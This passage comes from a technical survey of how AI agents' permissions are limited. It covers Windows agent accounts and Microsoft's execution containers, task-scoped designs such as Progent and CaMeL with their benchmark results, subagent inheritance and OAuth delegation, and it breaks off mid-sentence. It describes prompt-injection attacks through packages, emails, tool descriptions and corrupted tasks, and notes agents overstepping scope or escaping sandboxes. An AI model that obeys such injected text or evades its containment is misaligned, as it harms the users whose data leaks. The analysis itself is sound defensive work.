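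From build 26100.7344, Windows by default asks the user for consent when an agent requests files in these folders. Each agent has a settings page where the user can choose "Allow Always", "Ask every time" or "Never allow". Microsoft made this change after the criticism, but the criticism may not have caused it, because Microsoft had already said in October that it would add finer controls during the preview.

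Each of the three options applies to all six folders together. As Microsoft describes the page, a user who wants an agent to sort holiday photos can't give it access to Pictures without also giving it access to Documents. Under Microsoft's principles for the feature, an agent's privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound". The settings are specific to one agent, but access to six folders at once isn't very granular, and "Allow Always" has no end date.

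Only an administrator can turn the feature on, and this turns it on for every user of the machine. On a family computer, a parent who turned it on would also make agent accounts available in the sessions of the other parent and the children. After the change, each person could at least refuse an agent's request for their folders.

Whatever the user chooses, an agent account can use any folder that is open to all authenticated users, meaning everyone who has logged on to the machine with an account. Microsoft gives public profiles as an example. Folders created at the top level of the C: drive usually have such permissions too, and many developers keep their code there. An agent can also use any app installed for all users, unless someone reinstalls the app for particular people.

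### What a container policy contains

A separate account is awkward for a coding agent, which has to work on the developer's files with the developer's tools and settings. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a coding agent that runs in the session of the developer directing it, while its tools and code can run inside containers supplied by MXC. Microsoft released an early preview of MXC in June 2026 and made it generally available that October, with its code public.

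The program that hosts the agent gives MXC a command to run and a policy written in JSON, a common text format for settings. Spcnet.it's *Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC)* (2026) describes three parts of a policy:

- files: which folders the command may read, which it may also change, and which it may not use at all
- network: whether to block connections by default, and which destinations to allow
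- user interface: whether the command may use the clipboard, the display and other programs' windows

For example, a policy for building a program could make the source code read-only, let the command write to one output folder, and allow connections only to a package registry. Fixing the failing test would need a looser policy, because the agent has to change the source code.

*Microsoft Execution Containers*, the company's October 7 announcement, describes a coding agent that updates a website. The agent may change the site's repository, but it may only read the production server's configuration, to understand how the site runs. Without this limit, an agent might decide that editing the configuration is the quickest way to finish. The agent doesn't control the policy that sets these permissions, so neither it nor any code it writes can add to them.

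This works if the configuration is a file that the agent reaches through Windows. To guard against a deletion like the one at PocketOS, a policy could block the cloud company's address or the file containing the token, but it couldn't block harmful requests while allowing harmless ones. Read access can be dangerous too, since server configurations often contain passwords, and an agent that can read them may be able to send them to any destination on the allowed list.

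MXC has an audit mode that records every resource the command tries to use, so that a developer can base the policy on real behaviour. Spcnet.it warns that containment is effectively off in this mode, which makes it suitable only for code the developer controls. The recording also doesn't show which resources the agent needed. If the agent opened the browser profile without needing it, a careless developer could permanently allow that access. A policy based on ten recorded tasks may also block something that the eleventh needs.

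### From process to virtual machine

MXC is a common layer over several kinds of isolation. Origin examined the published code in June and counted ten. On Linux, MXC normally uses Bubblewrap, and on macOS it uses Seatbelt, the same mechanisms that coding agents' own sandboxes use. It adds more on Windows, which had no ready equivalent.

| Isolation on Windows | What separates the agent from the user | Intended use |
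|---|---|---|
| Process | Limits on files and network, within the user's own session | Coding agents and code that a model has just written |
| Session | A different account, desktop and clipboard | Long jobs and work in desktop apps |
| Linux container | A Linux environment inside Windows | Tools made for Linux |
| Micro-VM (experimental in October) | A small virtual machine, isolated by the processor | Sensitive data or untrusted code from outside |

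Process isolation, the default, builds on AppContainer, according to *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*. AppContainer is an older Windows feature that gives a process a second identity in addition to the user's. Windows then opens a file only if its access control list allows both identities. A contained test command could run under the developer's account and still fail to open the SSH key, because the key's list includes the developer but not the container.

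Session isolation closely resembles the agent workspace of 2025. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) explains that these sessions run under separate accounts, with either a local identity or one from Entra, Microsoft's identity service for companies. The separate desktop makes it harder for an agent to send false keystrokes to the user's programs or imitate their windows. The first release supported only sessions without an interactive desktop, so it could not be used for agents that need to click.

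Microsoft is developing micro-VMs because language models are getting better at escaping from sandboxes. A micro-VM isolates an agent more strongly than a process container does and uses fewer resources than a full virtual machine. Companies can also use Windows 365 for Agents to run the agent on a disposable cloud PC, where it can't access the user's local files unless somebody copies them there.

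The June preview could not yet be relied on for security. According to a copy of the project's introduction kept by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, some policies were known to be too permissive and "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently". On Windows, a policy also couldn't yet deny access to a particular path, so a developer who allowed access to the project folder had no simple way to exclude a settings file containing passwords.

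Microsoft made MXC generally available four months later, implying that it considered the worst of these problems fixed. But Microsoft was judging its own product, so developers who depend on an exclusion should test it by trying to open the excluded file from inside the container.

### Which agents use the containers

GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, was the first large adopter. According to GitHub (2026), a user turns on the local sandbox with a command during a session, and the shell commands that Copilot starts then run with restricted access to files, the network and system functions. Users who don't know about the command don't get this protection.

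*Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) lists other programs that supported MXC in October, including OpenAI's Codex, OpenClaw, Replit, LM Studio and Nvidia's OpenShell. Claude Code, Manus, Perplexity and several others were due to follow. Microsoft's developer site has since shown demonstrations by some of the second group, including Perplexity and the file-storage company Box.

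A developer can use MXC to contain the entire agent, just a plugin, or just the code that the model writes. If only shell commands run in a container, the agent's other tools need their own limits, as Claude Code's file-reading tool does. Users therefore can't tell from the phrase "supports MXC" which parts of an agent are contained or how strict the policy is.

An agent that runs into a limit also needs information about what happened. Millward says agents will be able to report that a permission is missing, choose a safe alternative, or ask the user or an administrator for access where the system supports it. This should avoid some of the confusion Cursor's users had when the model lacked information about which sites it could use.

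### Policies and discovery in companies

Companies often manage employees' PCs with Intune, a Microsoft service that sends settings to each machine. When MXC became generally available, Microsoft said that Intune policies for MXC's process containers would follow soon. These policies give administrators more control over how Windows handles an agent's request to create a container. *MXC Containment Policies To Control AI Agent Permissions And Access* (Nair, 2026) described them to administrators by November 20.

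These policies apply only to agents that use MXC. An employee could install one that doesn't, and it would run with all the employee's permissions. Microsoft's answer, announced at its Ignite conference in November, is to look for agents on company machines. *A guide to governing local AI agents with Intune* (2026) covers the discovery of "supported" local agents, so a script that an employee wrote may well go undetected.

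According to Burgerhout (2026), in *Microsoft Ignite 2026*, Intune gets its list of installed agents from Agent 365, Microsoft's management system for agents. If the list includes an agent that the company hasn't approved, Intune marks the whole device as noncompliant, and Entra blocks the device from company data. Companies already treat PCs with missing updates or unencrypted disks in much the same way, and Burgerhout sees the list of installed agents as one more input to that process. Approved agents work within Intune policies and execution containers. The feature was still in preview.

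Cutting off a device can stop an unapproved agent from using the company's online services through that PC, but it also disrupts the employee's other work. It doesn't change the agent's permissions on the PC, so documents already on the disk remain readable. Approving agents also takes work, because somebody has to decide which agents are acceptable and what each may use. Noureen (2026), in *Microsoft Expands Windows Security for AI and Enterprise IT*, expects companies to need new governance processes for this.

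### What a separate account changes

The clearest gain is in the logs, which now list the agent instead of the developer when the agent accesses a file. For agents that stay in the user's session, Microsoft plans to do something similar by tagging their processes and tokens, with Entra helping to distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. Neither method records whether the agent was following the user's request or a note it found in a package.

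A separate account also makes revocation simpler, because an administrator can disable it or remove it from a folder's access control list without locking the developer out. If the agent has a copy of the developer's token instead, the only equivalent is to stop the agent. Disabling the agent's account doesn't cancel a cloud key that the agent has already read, though. Agent accounts also need cleaning up. In the 2025 preview, some company machines kept profiles for these accounts after the user had closed Copilot.

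Separate accounts let an agent have different rights from the user, as least privilege requires, and from other agents. But the account outlasts the task, so an agent that fixes a test on Monday still has access to the code when it prepares a tax return on Tuesday, unless someone removes that permission. MXC can have the same problem, because a program may keep one container running for several tasks to avoid the delay of creating new ones. A developer can avoid this by starting a new container with its own policy for each task, but then has to write or generate those policies.

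Two agents with access to Documents can read and change each other's work there, even if they run under separate accounts. Shared folders also expose the user. If an agent adds a git hook to a project in Documents, the hook runs under the user's account the next time they use git, and it can read the SSH key that the agent's account couldn't.

### Android's older version of the idea

The main precedent for agent accounts is Android, which gives each app its own user number. The kernel stops a game from opening a banking app's private files, just as Windows stops the agent from opening the SSH key. Android shows that a check designed to separate people can also separate programs on a very large scale.

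Android gives every app a separate account, which protects it from the others. Windows gives separate accounts only to certain agents, while a person's ordinary programs still share that person's account. Android developers wrote for separate accounts from the beginning and expected their apps to have a private folder and little else. Windows programs are generally written to use the user's files and settings, which is one reason Microsoft gave agents access to six folders.

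In early versions of Android, an app with a single storage permission could read everything in a shared area, including other apps' downloads and the user's photos. Later versions limited most apps to files they had created or the user had picked. Microsoft could limit agents' access to the six folders in a similar way, though this would be harder to do for an agent than for a photo editor because an agent's next task may involve a different kind of file.

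Separate user numbers also didn't prevent the permission re-delegation that Felt and colleagues found between Android apps. An agent on Windows could exploit a helper program in the same way. Running registered MCP servers in the agent workspace reduces this risk because the servers then have no more access to the user's files than an agent does. But if a developer bypasses the registry and runs a file-search server under their own account, an agent that can send requests to that server could use it to read the SSH key.

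## Limiting permissions to a single task

An agent's account or sandbox usually stays the same from one task to the next, even when the tasks need different permissions. Several designs instead generate a new set of permissions for each task. This is practical because an agent receives its task as text before it acts, so a program can read the text, estimate which permissions the task needs, and have software outside the model refuse everything else.

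In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Halil Burak Noyan argues for limiting an agent's permissions to a single task. Issuing new permissions for every task was impractical for employees, but a small model can decide which permissions an agent gets in a fraction of a second. An agent also can't misuse a credential it never receives, however well it evades monitoring. However, nobody knows exactly which permissions a task needs until the work is done.

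### From request to revocation

A task-scoped grant covers only what one task needs and ends with the task. Let G be the set of permissions the agent gets. The designs differ mainly in how they carry out five steps:

1. **Derive.** A person, a set of rules or a model reads the request and lists the permissions in G.
2. **Issue.** Software starts a sandbox, creates a short-lived token, or loads G into a program that checks the agent's actions.
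3. **Check.** That software compares each action with G and blocks anything outside it.
4. **Extend.** If the agent needs something else, the system refuses or somebody enlarges G.
5. **Revoke.** When the task ends, the sandbox closes and the tokens expire.

The estimate can include permissions the task doesn't need, G − N(t), or omit permissions it does need, N(t) − G. Missing permissions stop the work or send the agent to step 4. A cautious estimate includes fewer unneeded permissions but usually omits more of the needed ones.

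### Predicting permissions from the task description

In Noyan's design for company agents, a role ceiling lists every permission the agent's department may use, and a classifier predicts from the task description which permissions the task needs. The agent receives only the permissions that appear in both sets, and a few fixed rules then remove dangerous combinations.

The classifier is a version of RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It gives each of 15 permissions a probability. As a precaution, the recommended settings require a probability of 0.8 for the riskiest permissions, 0.6 for the middle group and 0.4 for the safest.

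Noyan trained the classifier on 500 invented office tasks and tested it on another 100. The main measure weights each permission 3, 2 or 1 according to risk, and compares each design with an agent that always has all 15 permissions. The role ceiling alone reduced the weighted total by 27.9%. Adding the classifier increased the reduction to 84.4%.

That figure also counts permissions that the task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. With the ceiling and classifier together, 23% of tasks lacked at least one necessary permission. Before the experiments, Noyan had decided that realistic use required keeping this rate to 10% or less, with a precision of at least 0.90. No version of the classifier met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, withheld a necessary permission in only 11% of tasks at one comparable setting, but granted an unnecessary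 one in 42%, compared with 23% for RoBERTa.

The fixed rules had no effect on the classifier's output because it never contained a forbidden combination. Noyan also tested the rules without the classifier, as if an attacker had bypassed it. They removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the weighted permissions in three departments, but blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. One rule took away web requests from any agent that could also read uploaded files. Nearly all the blocked tasks used only one of the two permissions. Applying a rule only when an agent tries to use both should avoid blocking most of these tasks, but Noyan hasn't tested this.

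Better classification can't fix permissions that are too coarse. A single permission to read the database accounted for 34% of the weighted risk in the classifier's unnecessary grants, because it covers both harmless tables and customer records. For the failing test, a similar permission to read files wouldn't specify which folder.

### Rules that change during the task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) allows an agent's permissions to change as the agent learns more about its task. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to do whatever Alice's latest to-do email says. At first, the agent needs only to find that email. The email asks the agent to summarize the user's recent messages and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the agent then needs permission to read messages and to post on Slack.

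A Progent policy is a list of rules about tools and the values, or arguments, that the agent passes to them. One rule might allow the Slack tool only when the recipient is the user. Another might forbid transfers to a particular account. When the agent calls a tool, Progent does the following:

1. It selects the rules for that tool.
2. If a forbidding rule matches the arguments, it blocks the call.
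3. Otherwise, if an allowing rule matches, it lets the call through.
4. If no rule matches, it blocks the call.

The agent normally receives an error message explaining the block, so it can try another approach.

A model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools. It can propose changes after each tool call. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. Progent applies a new policy P′ automatically only if

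A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true, checks this condition. If P′ allows even one call that P did not, it counts as an expansion and needs approval, no matter how many other calls it removes. Without approval, the set of allowed calls can only shrink or stay the same.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated banking, travel, chat and office tasks while some of the data they read contains malicious instructions. Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% without much loss in completed tasks. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Handwritten rules blocked these attacks.

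In these main tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The solver therefore couldn't have stopped any malicious expansion, and the low figures depended on the model writing sensible rules. On AgentDojo, the first policy, with no later changes, reduced the attack success rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the policies, no attacks succeeded, but the researchers assumed the reviewer knew what to reject. Only 6% of proposed updates were expansions, so the reviewer wouldn't have had to respond constantly.

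### Tracking data through a fixed plan

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, controls where data may go as well as which tools the agent may call. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. It doesn't see any untrusted data.
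2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from an untrusted text, a second, quarantined model extracts it. This model can't call tools.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy function checks the labels and allows or refuses the call.

Suppose the program reads the messages in a chat channel, finds Bob's email address and sends Bob the time of a meeting. A malicious message can't add a step that sends the user's files somewhere, because the program is already written. It could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. A policy can prevent this by refusing recipients that come from untrusted sources. But it would also refuse Bob's real address, which came from the same channel, because the labels record only where a value came from,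 not whether it is correct.

CaMeL calls these labels "capabilities". They restrict what a program may do with a piece of data, unlike the object capabilities described earlier, which let a program use a resource.

CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026). No attack of the kind CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that on the median task, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens (the units of text a model processes) and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent.

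CaMeL's developers also demonstrated ways to leak information despite the labels. For example, if a program contacts a website only when a private value is high, the site's owner can learn something about the value from whether the request arrives. Errors can leak information in a similar way. Python makes such leaks harder to rule out because any error can change what the program does next. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises the use of Python for this reason.

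CaMeL checks its policies only while the program runs, so a task may fail after most of the work is done. Nikolaou and colleagues translate the program into a mathematical model and check that model before the program calls any tool. If a policy requires approval before a certain action, their system can find a route through the program that skips the approval and have the language model repair it. The translation is deliberately conservative about loops, so the system sometimes rejects safe programs.

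A more basic problem is that the privileged model has to write the program before it has seen any tool's output. This works for paying a known bill, but to fix a test, an agent normally reads the error before it knows which file to open, and it may need several attempts.

### Leases and a permission budget

Elastic least privilege is a proposal by Parkinson and colleagues for agents whose needs change. An agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can temporarily borrow others within an "envelope" set by its owner. The company's security team sets a ceiling by banning certain combinations of permissions for all agents. A separate program, the issuer, grants and withdraws the agent's credentials.

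Borrowing permissions draws on a budget that refills over time. In the proposal's example, permission to read has a weight of 1, to write 3 and to administer 9. The issuer multiplies the total weight by a factor that depends on how close the agent's session is to the dangerous combination mentioned earlier (untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change things). The factor is 1 if the session has involved none of the three, 1.5 after one and 3 after two. The issuer refuses any request that would add the third. Repeated requests also increase the amount deducted from the budget.

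The researchers apply this to a coding agent that has read public comments on a project, which count as untrusted input. Permission to read the project's code costs 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Permission to write to the public project adds the second part of the combination, so reading and writing together cost (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. If the agent requests both at once and keeps them for 20 minutes, it spends 240 units. If it reads for six minutes, then writes for six and gives both permissions back, it spends 93. (The second request slightly raises the price of writing.)

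A second example simulates the GitHub attack described earlier. The agent borrows access to eight private projects before its budget runs out. The ceiling stops it from publishing their code, because the session already involves untrusted input and sensitive data. The budget only limits how much private code the agent can read.

The session's history still restricts what the agent can do after it gives up a permission, because the model may retain what it read. This restriction also blocks some legitimate work. For example, an agent that has read outside comments and private code can't move any of that code to a public project unless the owner makes an exception.

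These examples come from a short simulation with made-up settings, and Parkinson and colleagues present no measurements. They don't know whether agents would choose lower-priced permissions if they could see the prices. The budget limits how much extra access an agent has and for how long, but an agent can publish a secret in seconds. The protection also assumes that every credential the agent can reach passes through the issuer. That assumption fails on an ordinary developer's machine, where keys are stored in hidden folders and startup scripts.

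GitHub already supports part of this idea by letting an app request a token that expires after an hour and covers only the repositories and permissions the app names. A developer could create one for each task, but these tokens don't include prices or a record of the session's history.

### How the designs did in later tests

Other researchers have rerun Progent and CaMeL and got weaker results. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran both on all of AgentDojo's tasks and attacks. CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only 30% of tasks when there was no attack. Progent completed 61% and let 3.8% of attacks through. Garby reran CaMeL on the banking tasks and found that its policy checks roughly halved the number of tasks completed. Both sources were promoting their own alternatives, but they used different setups and both found that CaMeL left many tasks unfinished.

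Some of the difference may come from preparation. CaMeL's privileged model writes its program before seeing any tool output, so it needs to know the output's format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) had to add these formats to the tools' descriptions to get reasonable results from CaMeL, whose developers had also added them. This takes a modest amount of work, once for each set of tools, but the agent is much less useful without it.

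Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a security company, tested Progent with a small open model on part of AgentDojo. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 25.8% to 4.2%. But the agent completed fewer tasks while under attack, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls, because a model kept writing and revising the policy.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports the harshest results. It argues that AgentDojo favours defences that fix a plan in advance, since only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan. All 60 tasks in the AgentDyn benchmark require this, and each also contains a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a shop's request to log in before paying.

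| Test | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Progent, *SecureClaw* | 3.8% | 61% with no attack |
| Progent, Narisetty and colleagues | 4.2% | 27% under attack (45% undefended) |
| Progent, Li and colleagues | 0% to 1.7% | 3% to 25% with no attack (10% to 60% undefended) |
| CaMeL, *SecureClaw* | 0% | 30% with no attack |
| CaMeL, Li and colleagues | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL completed none of AgentDyn's tasks with any of the four main models, so its perfect security score there means little. Progent had trouble choosing permissions from a larger set of tools, and its mistakes accumulated until it blocked nearly everything useful. Li and colleagues told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, so the results don't show how well these designs work when a person can approve new permissions.

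### Who writes the policy

| Design | Who sets the limits | What happens when the agent needs more |
|---|---|---|
| Noyan's scoping | People write the ceilings and prohibitions; a classifier chooses within them | The task fails or a person handles the request |
| Progent | A model, within any fixed rules that people add | The model proposes an expansion, which needs approval |
| CaMeL | People write the policies for tools; a model writes the program | The program has no step for it |
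| Elastic least privilege | The owner and security team | The agent borrows within its budget or the owner decides |

A person can write a precise policy for a recurring job, but writing one for every request would be tedious. Fixed rules are predictable, and an attacker's text can't change them, but crude ones can block a lot of ordinary work, as Noyan's prohibitions show. A model can adapt the policy to each request, but it makes mistakes and reads text that an attacker may have influenced.

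The user's request is the first such text. Noyan acknowledges that if somebody tampers with the task description, the classifier will grant too much, leaving the role ceiling and the prohibitions as the only limits. The tests included only legitimate tasks. Shi and colleagues assume that the user's request is harmless, but Narisetty and colleagues note that a user can be tricked into pasting somebody else's text into it. An employee did this in the Anthropic exercise described earlier.

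Tool descriptions are another source of untrusted text. *PACE* (2026) considers deployments in which the model that plans the task reads tool descriptions written by attackers. Progent's policy-writing model also receives the definitions of the available tools, so a malicious MCP server could try to influence the policy before the agent opens any files.

Progent is most vulnerable when it updates a policy, because the update uses text the agent has just read. Shi and colleagues therefore split the update into two model calls. The first decides whether a change might be necessary, without seeing the tool's output. If it might, the second sees the output and proposes a policy, and the solver flags any expansion of permissions. The researchers tried three attacks aimed at this process, again approving every change automatically, and the attacks' success rate rose only slightly.

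Narisetty and colleagues tried another attack, which presented the malicious action as a routine step that somebody had already authorised. It succeeded 2.6% of the time, less often than the standard attack, possibly because the milder wording was less persuasive to the agent. Both sets of results are encouraging, but the second set covers only one attack on one weak model.

Some tasks require the agent to act on outside text. If a user asks it to read an email and add any meeting it proposes to the calendar, the meeting details have to come from the email. In such cases, CaMeL has the user confirm the action. Security then depends on the user, whom an attacker can also try to deceive.

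An attacker may not need any permissions beyond those the task requires. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks that corrupt the user's own task. In one, an agent must settle a dispute over a damaged item. The order record allows a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence claims company policy adds $175 for repairs. The agent needs the refund tool either way, and the attack changes only the amount.

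One defence that restricted tool calls by policy barely reduced the success rate of such attacks, from 17.0% with no defence to 15.4%. A rule that took the amount from the order record would stop this attack, but whoever wrote the rule would have to know in advance that the order record was the right source for it. Shi and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs.

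### Tool calls and shell commands

Progent and CaMeL check tool calls, which works well when a tool does one thing, such as sending an email to a given address. But coding agents often have a tool that runs any shell command, and a rule about the command's text can't control the code that the command starts.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, tried to adapt Progent and CaMeL to an agent whose only tool was a shell. Their version of Progent broke each command into parts and compared them with a list of allowed operations. Their version of CaMeL was much simpler than the original and kept only a fixed policy, derived from the user's request, about where commands could send or write data.

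Neither version measurably reduced successful attacks on any of five models. The only clear change was an increase in the attack success rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 6.5% to 27.1% with Progent. Progent also cut the number of completed tasks by 64% to 75% on three of the four models for which the researchers measured it.

These figures may overstate how often attacks succeeded. A judging model counted any attack that changed what the agent did or decided, which may include attempts that the checks blocked. The researchers also limit their conclusion to their own adaptations. Still, the results give little reason to expect that rules designed for narrow tools will work on shell commands.

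Even with narrow tools, the tools Progent covers depend on how a developer installs it. Progent can run as a proxy between an agent and its MCP servers, which requires no changes to the agent. However, the proxy doesn't cover tools built into the agent, such as a coding agent's own file reader. To cover those, a developer has to add Progent to the agent's code.

Noyan's design and elastic least privilege work through credentials, so they can limit a shell command's access to an online service. They don't protect files on the developer's disk, including any older, broader tokens stored there.

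None of the four designs sets the kernel's limits on a process and its children, so the agent also needs a sandbox whose rules match the task. But a sandbox can't replace checks on tool calls. *Operationalizing CaMeL* gives the example of a sandbox that allows email, where an injected instruction can still make the agent send private data in a plausible message. A check that tracks where the data came from could block that message.

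Agents that work by looking at the screen are harder to control in either way because a click, unlike a tool call, doesn't indicate its purpose. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends CaMeL to such agents. With its strongest visual checks, the system used 6.57 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, and a fake cookie banner could still mislead it.

### A narrower grant for the failing test

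A request such as "Fix this failing test" is a poor basis for setting permissions automatically, because it leaves out the package registry, the project's location and the other folders that the code uses. The developer knows some of these details and can already limit permissions to the task by hand, using a container and a network proxy. The whole agent should run inside the container, so that its file-reading tool has the same limits as its commands.

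| What the agent receives | How the developer limits it | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to read and change the project | The container includes only the project folder | Mail, the SSH key, the browser profile and other projects |
| Permission to run the test | The test runs in the container, with a short list of environment variables | The cloud key in the shell and the connection to the SSH agent |
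| Downloads from the package registry | The proxy allows the registry's host | The cloud provider and most of the internet |
| A connection to its AI model | The proxy also allows the AI company's host | Other online services |

An agent asked to fix a test gets no GitHub token, because it can fix the test without publishing the result. If the test needs a database, the developer gives the agent a password for a practice copy.

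If a package contains instructions to put the SSH key in a bug report, the agent can't open the key or reach the site where it would post the report. It could still try to use the registry or the AI company's servers to leak a password stored in the project, since the proxy allows connections to both.

Suppose the error is in a library in a neighbouring folder. The container doesn't include that folder, so the agent can't open it. The missing access is the shortfall N(t) − G, and adding the folder is an expansion in Progent's sense. The agent should stop and name the folder it needs. The developer can then check in the project's settings whether the test uses that library.

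If the agent needs to read a library's code to find a fault, the developer can add the library's folder as read-only, which usually means restarting the container. The agent then can't change code that other projects may share, but it can write a proposed correction to a file in the project folder for the developer to review and apply. Permission to write to the library would save a step, but a mistake could then break every project that uses it.

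A sandbox that lets the user approve extra access during a session would avoid the restart. The developer would have to make sure the approval didn't carry over to the next task.

When the test passes, the developer stops the container, removes the registry from the proxy's list and deletes the practice password. The agent's changes to the project remain. If the developer later runs the tests in an ordinary terminal, any code the agent added to them will run with the developer's full permissions, much like the git hooks described earlier.

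## Passing permissions from one agent to another

Many agents start another agent, called a subagent, to do part of a task, or hand that part to a service on somebody else's computer. A container like the one in the failing-test example restricts a subagent that runs inside it, but it doesn't restrict a remote service. The container also doesn't give the subagent fewer permissions than its parent, even if the subagent needs far fewer.

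### What a subagent starts with

Suppose the agent fixing the test starts a subagent to read a library's documentation. Agent software can run several subagents inside one process, as separate conversations with a model. The kernel then applies one account and one sandbox to all of them, so it can't let one subagent edit code and restrict another to reading. Its logs can't show which subagent opened a file. The agent software has to enforce any differences in their permissions itself, unless it runs each subagent, or the commands each one issues, in a separate process with its own sandbox.

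*When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) examined how the open-source agent systems OpenClaw, Hermes and Agent Zero divide permissions. By default, OpenClaw gave a subagent every tool except four for managing sessions. A subagent with a small research job could therefore run shell commands, change files and browse the web. It could also fall back on its parent's login credentials. In practice, it also received the parent's chat history, including any malicious instructions the parent had read.

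These weaknesses appeared in tests of a standard OpenClaw installation and again with models from five other companies, which suggests that the fault is in the agent software rather than in a particular model. Some of the weaknesses don't apply to Hermes and Agent Zero, which have a simpler kind of subagent. The tests began with one agent already under an attacker's control, so they don't measure how often attackers gain that control.

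As a remedy, Cai and colleagues propose a registry that would record each subagent's tools when the subagent starts and block any other tool. A parent couldn't grant a tool it didn't have. They prove that a subagent would stay within its list if every tool call went through the registry. But like Progent, the registry couldn't control the code that a shell command starts.

### Impersonation and delegation

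A remote service can't check the account number of a process on the developer's machine, so it has to rely on the credential that arrives with the request. The internet standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes two ways for an agent to act for a user. Under impersonation, the service can't tell the agent from the user. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the credential records that it is acting for the user.

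The software company Red Hat calls impersonation the simplest approach, because a developer only has to pass the user's token to the agent. The agent can then do everything the token allows. If it passes the same token to a second agent, the logs show only the user at every step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cites a 2026 industry survey in which just 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems.

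Delegation makes the logs more useful, but it doesn't guarantee narrow permissions. A careless administrator can issue a delegation token that covers everything, and the standard also allows an impersonation token to be limited in scope or time.

### Permissions that the user and agent share

Red Hat built a demonstration in which an agent can do only what both it and the user are allowed to do. If P(u) is the user's set of permissions and P(a) is the agent's, then

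effective permissions = P(u) ∩ P(a).

In the demonstration, Bob can read Finance and Admin documents. An agent named summarizer-tech can read Finance and Engineering documents. When Bob uses this agent, the result is

{Finance, Admin} ∩ {Finance, Engineering} = {Finance}.

| Document | Bob alone | Bob through summarizer-tech |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering roadmap | No | No |
| Quarterly financial report | Yes | Yes |
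| Admin policies | Yes | No |
| HR guidelines | No | No |
| Public meeting summary | Yes | Yes |

Each further agent in a chain can only shrink the set of permissions. Alice can read Engineering and Finance documents. If she uses summarizer-tech, and it calls a second agent that can read Engineering and Admin documents, only the Engineering documents remain accessible.

The rule stops even an agent with access to every department from showing Bob the HR guidelines, so it would also block the earlier request for everyone's salaries. Like IPC Inspection on Android, it has the drawback of blocking an agent that is supposed to do something its user can't. The demonstration also refuses any request made without a user, which rules out an agent working on its own schedule.

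The intersection doesn't take the task into account. If Bob wants a summary of one financial report, the agent can still read every other Finance document. Something else, such as a narrower token, has to limit the agent to that report.

### Exchanging a token

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets an app use part of somebody's account at another service without knowing the password. Token exchange extends it to chains of services. Suppose the developer's agent asks a remote service to review a change, and the reviewer has to read the project on the website that hosts the code. The exchange could go like this:

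1. The agent sends the reviewer a request with a token issued for the developer.
2. The reviewer sends this token to an authorization server, the program that issues tokens, together with a token that identifies the reviewer. It names the code-hosting site and asks for permission to read.
3. The server checks both tokens against its policy. It then refuses or issues a new token.
4. The reviewer uses the new token at the code-hosting site. The token names the developer as the subject and the reviewer as the actor.

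The new token can be narrower than the old one and can expire quickly. In one of the standard's examples it lasts a minute. But the standard doesn't require either limit, so the protection depends on the server's policy.

A request that covers several services can produce a broader token than the task needs, because each requested permission applies at every service named. If an agent needs to read invoices and write reports, and requests both permissions for both services in one token, it asks for

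{read, write} × {invoices, reports},

which includes permission to change the invoices. It should request two tokens instead.

A token can also list earlier actors in the chain. In the standard by Jones and colleagues, this list is for information only. A service deciding whether to allow a request must consider only the token's main contents and the current actor. Red Hat's demonstration instead checks the permissions of everyone in the chain. It also puts the agent in the field the standard uses for the user, and the user in the field for the actor, so a service that followed the standard would misread the token.

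*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) is an individual's draft, not an adopted standard. It argues that existing specifications provide useful parts but no consistent way to describe who acts for whom across different kinds of token.

### Macaroons

With token exchange, an agent has to ask a server for a narrower credential. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduces a credential that its holder can narrow without contacting anyone. The holder can add restrictions, called caveats, but can't remove existing ones.

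Their example is a storage service that keeps data in numbered chunks. The service has a secret key K and creates a macaroon with a random identifier. H is a keyed hash function, which combines a key and a text into a short value from which nobody can feasibly recover the key. The signatures are

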